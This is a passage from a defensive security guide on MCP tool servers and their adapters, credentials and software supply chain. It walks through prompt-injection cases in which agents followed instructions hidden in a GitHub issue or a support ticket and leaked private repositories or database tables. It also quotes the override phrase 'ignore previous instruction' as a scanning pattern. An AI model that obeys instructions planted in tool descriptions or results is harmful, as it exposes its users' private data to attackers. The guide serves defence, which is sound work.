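| Bridge | A client that uses one transport and a server that uses the other | One user's login to the remote server | mcp-remote |
| Gateway | Many clients and many tool servers, behind one address | A credential for each server behind it | Cloudflare's MCP server portals |
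| Connector | A tool server and a company system | An account or key in that system | The database code in the order database server |

The harm from a break-in depends on how much access these credentials give. A bridge on a laptop may hold one person's login to one server, while a gateway may hold a key to every system the company has connected to its assistant. A gateway should therefore run on its own machine and receive patches promptly.

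### What a call can lose on the way

Suppose the example company adds a second tool server for parcels and puts both servers behind a gateway. A clerk who may see only northern orders asks which ones shipped late:

1. The clerk logs in to the staff assistant, which obtains a token with the clerk's ID and the scope `orders:read`.
2. The framework adapter fetches the tools and gives the model a single list. Both servers have a tool called `search`. If an adapter drops the server's name, the model may pick the wrong tool, and the log won't show which server ran it.
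3. The framework runs the chosen tool like any other function. If the programmers attached the approval prompt to a different part of the assistant, the call goes ahead without approval.
4. The gateway checks the clerk's token, then calls the order database server with a credential of its own. The server receives the gateway's identity and scopes instead of the clerk's.
5. The server logs in to the database as `orders_reader`, and the database returns late orders from every region.

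The clerk has now seen orders from the whole country, although every program followed its settings. The company can fix steps 2 and 3 in the assistant's own code by naming the tools `orders_search` and `parcels_search` and putting the approval check inside the one function that sends calls. Keeping the clerk's identity is harder because every program on the route has to pass it on. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists the parties that may be involved: a user, a host, clients, servers, authorization servers and the systems behind the servers.

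Some gateways drop the user's identity by design. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) explains how to connect a bot that can't log in through a browser. The operator turns off user authentication for each linked server, and the portal then uses an administrator's credential instead of a separate grant for each user. This is reasonable for a bot that isn't acting for a particular person, but the change applies to the whole server, so a company whose staff and bots share a server should check which credential the staff's calls carry.

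The Coalition for Secure AI wants every request to be traceable from the user or agent that started it, through any servers in between, to the tool that acted. It recommends that the host, client and server each log the tool, its inputs and the prompt that led to the call. A gateway can do much of this logging in one place, but its log is only useful if the gateway can identify the user.

### The flaw in the mcp-remote bridge

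Many host applications could once start local tool servers but couldn't connect to remote ones. The mcp-remote bridge filled this gap, and a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the sequence:

1. The host application starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and mcp-remote contacts the remote server over HTTP.
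2. The remote server asks for a login and supplies the address of its login page.
3. mcp-remote passes this address to a library called `open`, which is supposed to show the page in the user's browser.
4. On Windows, `open` puts the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows command shell. PowerShell could execute part of a malicious address as a command, with the user's rights.

On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs this way but had little control over their inputs. Even if the user chose a legitimate server, an attacker on the same local network could intercept an unencrypted connection and supply the address. A developer at the example company who used the bridge to reach the order database server over plain HTTP would have been exposed to this attack.

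The command injection flaw in the mcp-remote bridge was rated 9.6 out of 10 and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Glen Maddern, the bridge's main maintainer, fixed it in version 0.1.16, which users then had to install. MITRE's official record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), includes a CISA assessment from the day of publication that lists no exploitation.

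The operator of an honest tool server could do little about the flaw except require encryption. The official TypeScript SDK also handled the login address before the bridge did, and accepted it without checking that it led to a web page. Model Context Protocol's guidance for client developers is now to accept only `https` login addresses, or `http` ones on the same machine, and never to open them through a shell. Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop can connect to remote servers directly, so many users no longer need a bridge and would do better to remove it than to keep it patched.

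### The confused deputy problem

The confused deputy problem occurs when a program acting for a caller uses its own broader rights to do something the caller is not allowed to do. The clerk's question is a simple case. The database confirmed that `orders_reader` is allowed to read all regions, but nobody checked whether the clerk is.

A less obvious form affects tool servers that log users in to an outside service, such as a calendar company. The server has one fixed ID at that service, which it uses for all of its own clients. Model Context Protocol explains how an attacker can exploit this:

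1. An employee approves the tool server's access to the calendar service. The service stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the tool server, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends the employee a link.
3. The employee clicks the link. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips its approval page.
4. The tool server sends a login code to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the calendar as the employee.

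The calendar service can't tell the attacker's client from the employee's, because both use the server's ID. The tool server therefore has to show its own approval page, naming the client, the permissions and the return address, before it sends anyone to the calendar service. It must also store approvals separately for each client. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated the kind of automatic registration used in step 2, but Model Context Protocol warns that the attack still applies to some servers.

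### Shared accounts, forwarded tokens and exchanged tokens

A tool server can log in to the system behind it in three ways.

| | Shared service account | Forwarded user token | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights apply | The server's, for every user | The user's, as far as the token reaches | The user's, for one system and fewer operations |
| What the system's log shows | Only the server | The user, but perhaps not the server | The user and the server |
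| What an intruder on the server gets | Everything the account can reach | Tokens that may work on several systems | Tokens that work on one system for a short time |
| Position under MCP | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed; the Coalition for Secure AI recommends it |

Forwarding a token keeps the user's identity with almost no work, but a system that accepts forwarded tokens has to accept tokens meant for another service. This defeats the audience check that the tool server makes when a token arrives.

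In a token exchange, the tool server sends the user's token to the authorization server and asks for a new one for a named system. Suppose a tool needs to look up a parcel in the company's warehouse system. The new token might contain:

```json
{"sub": "employee-4821",
 "act": {"sub": "orders-server"},
 "aud": "https://warehouse.example.internal",
 "scope": "parcels:read",
 "exp": 1796472300}
```

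The `sub` field still names the clerk, and `act` names the server acting for the clerk. The warehouse system can apply the clerk's rights and record both names. An intruder who steals this token can't use it to read orders, and in this example it expires 55 minutes before the clerk's original token. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret key so a copy of the token is useless by itself.

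Exchange requires an authorization server that supports it and a target system that accepts such tokens. The order database probably expects a password. The company could instead create a database account for each region and let the tool server choose one according to the employee's token. PostgreSQL's row-level security, a set of rules about which rows an account may see, then enforces the limit:

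```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY north ON orders FOR SELECT TO orders_north
  USING (region = 'north');
```

The first command affects every ordinary account, so the web shop's account needs its own rule or its queries will return no orders. Some programs use a single account and store the employee's ID in a database setting that the rules read. That is unsafe with `execute_sql`, because the model's query could change the setting.

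Companies have also avoided individual logins because employees had to approve each server separately. An MCP extension that became stable in June 2026 removes the need for these approvals. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes how the client gets a signed grant from the company's identity provider when the employee logs in, then exchanges it for a token at the tool server's authorization server. Administrators decide by group and role who may use which server, and the decisions leave one audit trail. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. The extension covers only the client's access to the tool server, so the server still needs a separate way to access the warehouse system or the database.

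### How tool descriptions and results carry instructions

The model receives tool descriptions and results from the framework adapter as text, along with the user's question and the company's instructions, and cannot reliably tell information from commands.

A malicious server can therefore put an instruction in a tool's description, such as one to copy a customer list into one of the tool's inputs. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this tool poisoning. The instruction can also be in other parts of the schema, such as a hidden input or a default value. A server may change a description after somebody has approved it. An honest server's results can also contain instructions, as with the customers' delivery notes.

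An adapter that combines several servers increases this risk. If it combines a weather server with an order server, for example, the model reads the weather server's descriptions alongside the order tools. An instruction in those descriptions can lead the model to call the order database, and the order server receives a valid call with a valid token.

Adapters can leave out tools that nobody needs, label each result with its source and remove invisible characters. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but an operator should still expect some, and the adapter's credentials determine how much the attacker gets from them.

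### The GitHub and Supabase demonstrations of 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, showed how one issue on a public repository could expose private code and personal information. The researchers used a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers opened one that contained hidden instructions for an AI agent. When the account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the private repositories and put what it found, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request.

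Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many people choose "Always Allow". The GitHub server's code worked as designed. The decisive setting was the credential, which covered the whole account. With a token for only the public repository, the model could have followed the same instructions and found nothing private to publish.

Within weeks, the security company General Analysis followed with a demonstration involving Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. In its scenario, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list recent support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) points out that Cursor used the `service_role` account, which bypasses all row-level security. The assistant could therefore read private tables and write their contents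 into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. A read-only account would have prevented that write, and an account limited to the tickets table would have left little to steal.

*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (bilharmer, 2025), Supabase's reply, states that no customer had reported such a leak. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings to the model and tested the warnings on weaker models, but found that they reduced the risk without eliminating it. It advises customers to keep AI agents away from production data.

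GitHub's changes mostly control the text that reaches or leaves the model. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan tool inputs for passwords and keys before they reach a public repository. This stops a leaked key but probably not a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible text by default and added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds public-repository issues and comments written by people who can't change the code. This mode would have blocked Invariant's issue, but it also hides outsiders' genuine bug reports.

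The lockdown mode itself turned out to mishandle users' credentials. To decide whether to trust an author, the server checks that author's permissions on GitHub. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that, when several people used one server over HTTP, it made these checks with the first user's credentials until somebody restarted it. The check could therefore give the wrong answer for everyone else and let an outsider's text through to the model. If the first user's token expired, the check failed for all users. Someone running the server alone on a laptop would not notice the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected and rates the flaw 6.0.

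Supabase took more than a year to narrow its credentials. Until August 2026, a personal access token could do anything that its owner's account could do, according to Supabase (2026). The first narrower tokens didn't work with the MCP server, but narrower tokens now do. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool needs. New tokens from the dashboard are limited by default. Older full-access tokens still work, even on projects created after the tokens were issued, so operators should find and replace them. Supabase also notes that the MCP server in self-hosted Supabase doesn't support OAuth 2.1, so the operator has to control access in another way.

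Narrow credentials limit the harm from an attack whichever model the company uses. Claude 4 Opus is several generations old, and current models may well ignore the text that fooled it. But in tests published in October 2026, Ananto and colleagues still got six agent frameworks to run tools with an attacker's inputs.

### Storing, rotating and revoking secrets

Many tool servers depend on secrets that don't expire on their own. Zhou and colleagues found that 2,312 of the 4,740 public servers with a login, or 49%, relied on fixed tokens or API keys, while the rest used OAuth. This rate doesn't measure how many servers have leaked their secrets.

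Some adapters leak credentials, often through published code. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) used automated analysis on 10,655 MCP servers and found privacy leaks in every programming language it covered. The leaked data included access tokens and plain-text passwords. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found a working key for Google's Gemini models in the code of a server for Excel files. Credentials can also leak through configuration examples. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a template that the directory mcp.so gives developers, which includes a GitHub token. A developer who pastes in a working configuration also publishes the token it contains.

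| Where the secret is | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Program code | Everyone with a copy, which means the public if the code is open |
| Configuration file | Other programs under the same account, and anyone who gets a backup or an accidental upload |
| Environment variable | All code in the process and, by default, any program that it starts |
| Secret manager | Programs and people whom the manager's rules admit |

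Environment variables keep secrets out of the code, but a single carelessly written tool can expose them all. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of a tool that prints the environment, revealing every key in it to the model. The paper recommends a secret manager, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, which stores secrets centrally and releases them to approved programs.

A secret manager keeps the password out of files, can log each request for it, and lets the company change it in one place. It doesn't protect the password from an intruder who controls the tool server, because the server can still fetch it. On a rented machine, the server often proves its identity to the manager with the machine's cloud credentials. A request forgery flaw that exposes those credentials could therefore expose the password too.

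To rotate the database password without an interruption, the company can keep two accounts with the same rights:

1. Create a new password for the unused account and put it in the secret manager.
2. Restart the tool server so that it switches to that account.
3. Check that nothing still connects through the old account, then disable it until the next rotation.

After a theft, disabling the account isn't enough, because PostgreSQL leaves its existing connections open. The administrator has to close them as well:

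```sql
ALTER ROLE orders_reader NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
  WHERE usename = 'orders_reader';
```

Similarly, a tool server that checks only an access token's signature, audience and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. The client uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new access tokens. For clients that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, the Model Context Protocol requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

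Each adapter should have its own credential. If the gateway, a bridge and a nightly report all share one token, revoking it stops all three, so the company may hesitate to revoke it during an incident. Some suppliers can also set an expiry date for a credential. Supabase's *Feature Preview* describes database access that expires after anything from a few minutes to 90 days.

### Why adapters often have no owner

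Companies tend to treat adapters as background infrastructure and pay them little attention. The framework adapter is installed as a library, the bridge is one line in a developer's configuration file, and somebody set up the gateway during a trial. As with the database account, each team relies on the other, in this case to check the user's rights, and neither reads the adapter's code.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an inventory that records the version, owner and purpose of every MCP server. A company that follows this literally could miss its framework adapter, because the adapter isn't a server.

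The example company should add each adapter to the inventory, with a named owner and the credentials it holds. After every upgrade, the owner can have a northern clerk and a southern clerk ask the assistant for the same list of late orders. If both get the same rows, or if the tool server logs both calls under the same user, an adapter has dropped their identities.

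## Packages, registries and updates from third parties

The example company's framework adapter and SDK both came as packages, which are bundles of code that an installer downloads from a public index. Most packages also bring in dependencies, which are other packages they need, often from people the company has never heard of. All of this code runs with the tool server's rights, so the author of a malicious package doesn't need to find a flaw in the server.

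### From the repository to the operator's machine

A third-party server usually reaches an operator in five stages:

1. A developer writes the code in a public repository, usually on GitHub.
2. The developer uploads a package to an index, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.
3. The developer or someone else lists the server in an MCP registry or marketplace, where people search for servers.
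4. The operator installs it, often with a launcher such as `uvx` or `npx`, which downloads the package with its dependencies and starts the server.
5. The developer releases a new version, and the launcher may fetch it the next time the server starts.

| Stage | Who could check | What they normally check |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The maintainers, and anyone who reads the code | Whatever the project decides; a lone developer may have no reviewer |
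| Package index | The index's staff and outside researchers | The uploader's login, and malware, often only after publication |
| Registry | The registry's staff | Who owns the name; many marketplaces check less |
| Operator's machine | The operator | Often only that the server works |
| Update | The operator | Often nothing, because the launcher installs it automatically |

The official MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, and package indexes host their code. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or domain in a server's name. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry also checks that an npm package contains the same server name, so people can't list someone else's package as their own. The registry leaves security scanning to the package indexes and other marketplaces. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite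 permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A listing is therefore evidence of who published a server, but it doesn't show what the code does.

Package indexes can't inspect everything. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to report malware, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A package can also differ from its supposed source repository, so an operator who reads the code on GitHub may install different code.

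### The study of 67,057 servers

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, two researchers at the University of Delaware examined how an attacker could take over a listing that people already trust. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Some listings led to the same repository, so the number of distinct servers is lower.

Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mostly link to code elsewhere, and 99% of their 52,539 listings lead to GitHub. Whoever controls the GitHub address controls what users of the listing install. The researchers found four openings for an attacker, the last of them on npm:

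| Opening | How an attacker could use it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted GitHub account | Register the old name, which GitHub releases after 90 days, and recreate the repository | 212 listings |
| Renamed GitHub account | Register the old name and recreate the repository, which ends GitHub's redirect to the new one | 304 listings |
| Leaked GitHub token | Use it to change the server's code | 9 tokens in 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so, of which 5 still worked |
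| Similar package names | Publish a copy with a different prefix or suffix | 408 groups of similar names on npm, 80.6% of them with different developers |

The first two openings affect about 1% of the listings in the four registries. The researchers didn't register any of the accounts, and some of the deleted names may still have been in their 90-day waiting period. Most of the similar names are probably legitimate, since several developers may write a server for the same product.

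Attackers use lookalike package names. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a record in a public database of flaws and malware, describes an npm package called `mcp-server-postgres`. It imitated the MCP project's own `@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres` and sent out the computer's hostname during installation. A developer at the example company who typed the name from memory could have installed it. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes packages with names close to `claude-code` and other popular tools, which added a malicious MCP server to coding assistants such as Cursor.

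The Delaware researchers also built MCPInspect, a program that checks a server before installation. It first tests whether the link works, whether the GitHub account still exists and whether the repository contains anything. It then runs Semgrep, which searches source code for patterns that often indicate a flaw. For each match, MCPInspect checks whether a tool uses that code. Finally, it searches the tool descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for labels such as `<important>`, which attract a model's attention.

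MCPInspect flagged 833 servers with vulnerable code in the four registries. The share of servers flagged ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in mcp.so. The researchers checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found 4 false alarms, so about 90% of the warnings in that sample were correct. They didn't measure how many flaws MCPInspect missed. It reads only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it overlooks tools that a server adds while running. The results can help people choose which servers to inspect, but they don't estimate how many servers are unsafe.

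The program also flagged 18 servers for suspicious descriptions, but most were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five included instructions for the model to use another tool by name, which can go wrong when two servers have tools with the same name. The study reports no confirmed attack among the 18. This absence is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an attacker can easily avoid a fixed list of phrases.

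### What the marketplaces accepted

OX Security submitted a harmless proof-of-concept server to 11 marketplaces, and 9 accepted it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says they did so without any review. Operators therefore shouldn't treat a marketplace listing as a sign that anyone has examined the code.

The test doesn't show how many people would have installed the server, or how quickly the marketplaces would have removed it after a complaint. It also doesn't show that criminals were using this route, though other evidence shows that they were in at least one case.

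In August 2026, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 440 npm packages by stealing developers' credentials and using them to infect more projects. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports that the worm also reached V.A.P.E., a cryptocurrency security tool listed as a server in the official MCP Registry. The server's PyPI package was clean, so scanning it would have found nothing, but its GitHub repository contained settings files that could start the malware when a developer opened the project in VS Code or Claude Code. OX doesn't say how many people opened the repository.

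OX recommends installing servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's MCP registry. This reduces the risk from impostors, but checking a publisher's identity doesn't help when an attacker has taken over that publisher's account. Automatic scanning has gaps too. GitHub, which runs npm, announced malware scanning for new uploads on 28 July, days before the outbreak.

### The hijacking of LiteLLM

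On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, to PyPI. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for other machines.

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains how the malware reached a tool server at the company:

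1. An engineer's copy of Cursor started a local MCP server through `uvx`.
2. The server depended on LiteLLM but didn't specify a version.
3. `uvx` downloaded the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.
4. Version 1.82.8 installed a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so the malware ran without anyone using LiteLLM.

A bug in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the engineer's computer froze. Without that bug, the theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer. No model had done anything wrong, and FutureSearch had already mostly stopped using the server.

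Accounts of the attack's duration and reach differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes | No figure |

The middle row comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, and the last from Dholakia and Jaffer. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it runs the index and published its report nine days after the attack. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, though, since version 1.82.7, for example, ran its malicious code only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. None of the three sources gives the number of tool servers affected.

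Exposure depended on which LiteLLM versions a package accepted. A package that required `litellm==1.80.0` was safe, while one that accepted `litellm>=1.80` could install the malware. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed a malicious version.

### Changes after approval

A review covers only the version reviewed, but a launcher may later install a different one. This happened with `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's developer. Those emails could include password resets and invoices.

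Postmark had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own server on npm. According to Koi, the developer had copied code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and used the same name. Anyone who reviewed the official repository would have approved code that the npm package no longer matched.

The malicious version came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. OSV's record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. Koi's estimate of about 300 affected organisations is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth led to active use. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads in total, so the package was probably less established than Koi's account suggests. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already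 installed.

A server can also change its behaviour without an update. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The NSA also warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without asking the user again. The four host applications in the Delaware study accepted updated descriptions without checking them. An operator can save the tool list at approval and have a gateway block the server if a later list differs.

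### Pins, hashes, signatures and parts lists

A version pin names one exact release, so the launcher can't silently move to the next. In the configuration for a local server, it might look like this:

```json
{"command": "uvx", "args": ["orders-mcp@1.4.2"]}
```

Model Context Protocol tells users to always specify an exact version, but warns that this doesn't pin the package's dependencies. Pinning only FutureSearch's server would still have let `uvx` fetch the malicious version of LiteLLM.

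A lock file records the exact version of every dependency. It should also contain a hash for each file, which is a fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. The installer calculates the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions without hashes and therefore doesn't produce a proper lock file.

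Hashes matter because a release on PyPI can contain several files, and until July 2026 someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to its announcement, quoted by Willison. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

The operator of a server in a container can pin its image by digest, a hash of the whole image. This also fixes the dependencies inside the image, provided the container doesn't download more when it starts. Docker similarly ties each local server in its MCP catalogue to an exact commit, a recorded state of the source code.

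The following table shows how each measure would have worked against the two malicious packages.

| Measure | LiteLLM, March 2026 | `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pin on the tool server | No protection when LiteLLM was an unpinned dependency | Protection for users who had pinned a clean version |
| Lock file with hashes | Protection if it was older than the attack | Protection if it was older than version 1.0.16 |
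| Signature from the build system | Possible warning, if the project had used one | None, because the developer published the malicious version |
| Parts list | A quick way to find affected servers | A quick way to find affected servers |
| Private registry | Protection unless somebody approved the new version | Protection unless somebody approved the new version |
| Three-day wait before new releases | Protection | Probably none |

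Signatures help when an attacker steals a publishing token. PyPI's digital attestations are signed records that connect a package to its source code and the automated workflow that built it. They are available to projects that use Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack. FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack, but this may be too optimistic because the attackers got in through LiteLLM's automated workflow. Signatures also can't detect a malicious line added by an honest-looking developer.

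A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component in a program, with its version. It lets the example company find out within minutes whether any of its servers contains LiteLLM 1.82.8, though it doesn't block anything. Without an SBOM, somebody has to search each machine, and developers often don't know what their dependencies depend on. The company should generate the list from the finished image, because a list based on the source code can miss packages that the build added.

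A private registry offers only servers and versions that the company has approved. The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service for this, after a code review under the company's strictest rules. The MCP Registry stores only descriptions, so the company also needs a private package index for the files. The company must block its machines from reaching the public indexes, or developers can bypass the private one.

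### What pinning costs

Pinning a package to a reviewed version keeps out later malicious releases, but also later security fixes. If nobody updates the pin, the server keeps every flaw that researchers discover in that version after the review.

A waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, is a compromise. The installer ignores releases younger than a set age, which gives researchers time to find malware. In `uv`, the program behind `uvx`, two lines set a wait of three days:

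```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

Other installers, including pip and npm, now have similar settings. A three-day wait would have been more than enough against the LiteLLM attack, but it would probably have failed against `postmark-mcp`, which entered the public malware database nine days after its malicious release. In the August outbreak, two infected npm packages stayed available for about three days. A longer wait would keep out more malware but also delay more fixes.

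Delaying updates can be dangerous. Attackers began looking for vulnerable Langflow servers about 20 hours after the advisory in March, so an operator who waited three days to install a fix could have left a server exposed to them for about 52 hours. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a vulnerability scan. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default. Willison recommends watching the release notes and security advisories for each dependency.

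The example company should create a new lock file for each weekly image rebuild, using only releases that are at least three days old, and test the image before deploying it. Rebuilding from an unchanged lock file reinstalls the same old libraries, while rebuilding without one can install releases published that morning. When an advisory affects the server, the person responsible for the image can approve that one fix without the three-day wait.

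### Reference and archived servers

Pinning a package version is of little use once the package stops receiving fixes. The MCP project maintains seven reference servers, including Filesystem and Git, which developers often copy or install directly. The project describes them as educational examples and "not as production-ready solutions". The maintainers fix flaws in them, as they did with Filesystem and Git, but operators have to add the safeguards their own use requires.

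The NSA's guide is less clear on this point because it presents the project's list of reference servers as a way to find reliable integrations. The maintainers' warning is a better source on what they support.

Another 13 reference servers are archived, including those for GitHub, Slack, Google Drive, PostgreSQL and SQLite. According to the archive's notice, copied in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, these servers will receive no security updates or bug fixes. Yet the main project's README still contains sample configurations that start the archived GitHub and PostgreSQL servers without specifying a version, so developers who copy them will run unmaintained software.

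The archived PostgreSQL server would look ideal to the example company because the project describes it as offering read-only database access. An inventory that only compares each installed version with the newest would not reveal that the server is abandoned, since its last release remains the newest. The inventory should therefore also record the date of the last release and whether the project still accepts security reports.

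## Duties that span the layers and how to assign them

The platform team looks after the host, the network team the firewall, and the database team its accounts. None of them needs a full inventory of tool servers to do its job well, but somebody has to keep one up to date. Four other duties have the same problem: approving new tools, keeping logs that investigators can join across layers, responding to incidents, and retiring old servers and accounts.

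### Inventory and approval

The NSA wants the inventory to include each server's known security concerns as well as its version and patch history, so that staff can respond quickly when a flaw becomes public. The Coalition for Secure AI adds automatic discovery of servers that nobody registered, and rules that remove outdated ones. An entry should also list what the server uses, because whoever changes or retires it will need to know:

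```yaml
name: orders-server
owner: Platform engineer
purpose: Lets staff ask questions about orders
image: orders-server:2026-12-01
last_upstream_release: 2026-11-18
address: 10.0.0.5:8080
tools: [execute_sql, count_orders]
database_account: orders_reader
approved: 2026-12-02
review_by: 2027-06-02
```

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping a list of approved servers, each with a documented security review, and re-certifying them regularly. A trusted server can later gain new capabilities without further approval, so the example company should approve a specific version with its tool list and database account, and treat a change to any of these as a new request.

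Two people other than the developer who wants the tool should approve each request. The security lead can judge the code and the login, but the head of sales is better placed to decide whether clerks should see customers' addresses.

### Logs that investigators can join

According to the NSA, many MCP implementations log nothing or only basic operational data. It recommends logging every tool call with the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The company can later use the hash to check whether a leaked file exactly matches a result, without storing the result itself in the log. The NSA also recommends sending these records to the company's existing security monitoring system, which can raise an alert about repeated malformed requests or failed permission checks.

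Separate logs are hard to use if nothing connects them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, because it can link all the steps of one request. Each request gets a trace ID, which every program passes on and writes in its log. For the clerk's question about late orders, the logs might contain:

| Log | Who it shows | What it shows | Trace ID |
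|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | `employee-4821` | The question, and the tool the model chose | `4bf92f35` |
| Reverse proxy | The assistant's machine | A call to `execute_sql` | `4bf92f35` |
| Tool server | `employee-4821` | The query and a hash of the result | `4bf92f35` |
| Database | `orders_reader` | The query | `4bf92f35`, in a comment before the query |

The last row takes the most work. PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary queries by default, so the database team has to turn on query logging. The programmers also have to make the tool server put the trace ID in a comment before each query. Each change is of little use without the other, and neither team needs them for its daily work, so they're easy to leave undone.

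The logs need protection because they contain employees' questions and perhaps customers' details. The company should limit who can read them and decide when to delete them. It should also send them to another machine, since an intruder who controls the tool server could erase local copies. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and recommends records that cannot be altered, showing who requested an action and how it was authorised.

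### Incident response and retirement

The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance with agencies from four other countries, including the NSA. The directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and assess how it would affect their operations. In July, the directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to interrupt or halt agents. The Coalition for Secure AI wants operators to be able to return to the previous version after a bad update.

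Someone must also have the authority to use these controls at two in the morning. If the platform engineer has to find a manager before switching off the order database server, an intruder gets more time. The company should decide in advance who may stop which server, and write down the steps:

1. Block the server's network access and pause its container. `docker pause` keeps the contents of memory for investigators, while deleting the container destroys them.
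2. Disable the database account and close its open connections, in case the intruder has copied the password.
3. Revoke the tokens and keys that the server held.
4. Copy the logs from every layer before any of them reach their deletion date.

Retiring a server involves similar work without the urgency. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for procedures that remove deprecated servers completely. For the order database server, that means deleting the container and image, the database account, the stored password, the registration with the identity vendor, the firewall rule and the DNS name. Staff often stop after deleting the container because nothing visible is still running. The database account then still works for anyone with an old copy of the password.

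### A study of where each defence belongs

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues at Old Dominion University, 2026) sorts 49 attacks into six layers and proposes which part of an MCP system should stop each one. Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point where someone has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a fallback layer that limits the damage if prevention fails.

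Their main example is a server that turns malicious after approval. The registry is the primary layer, since it can examine the server before anyone installs it. But the registry checks only a fixed description, and the server misbehaves later, so the fallback is the host application, which can monitor the tool while it runs. *MCP-38*, by contrast, groups threats by the kind of remedy they need, which helps an operator choose a control but doesn't show who should apply it.

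The researchers then judged which of the attacks each of 13 defence products could address. The table shows the number of attacks in each layer and the highest coverage by a single product, as given in the paper's summary table.

| Primary layer | Attacks | Highest coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 9 | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host application | 13 | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
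| Client and SDK | 11 | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP |
| Server and tools | 6 | 50% | MCP Guardian, ToolHive |
| Transport and network | 4 | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% | ToolHive |

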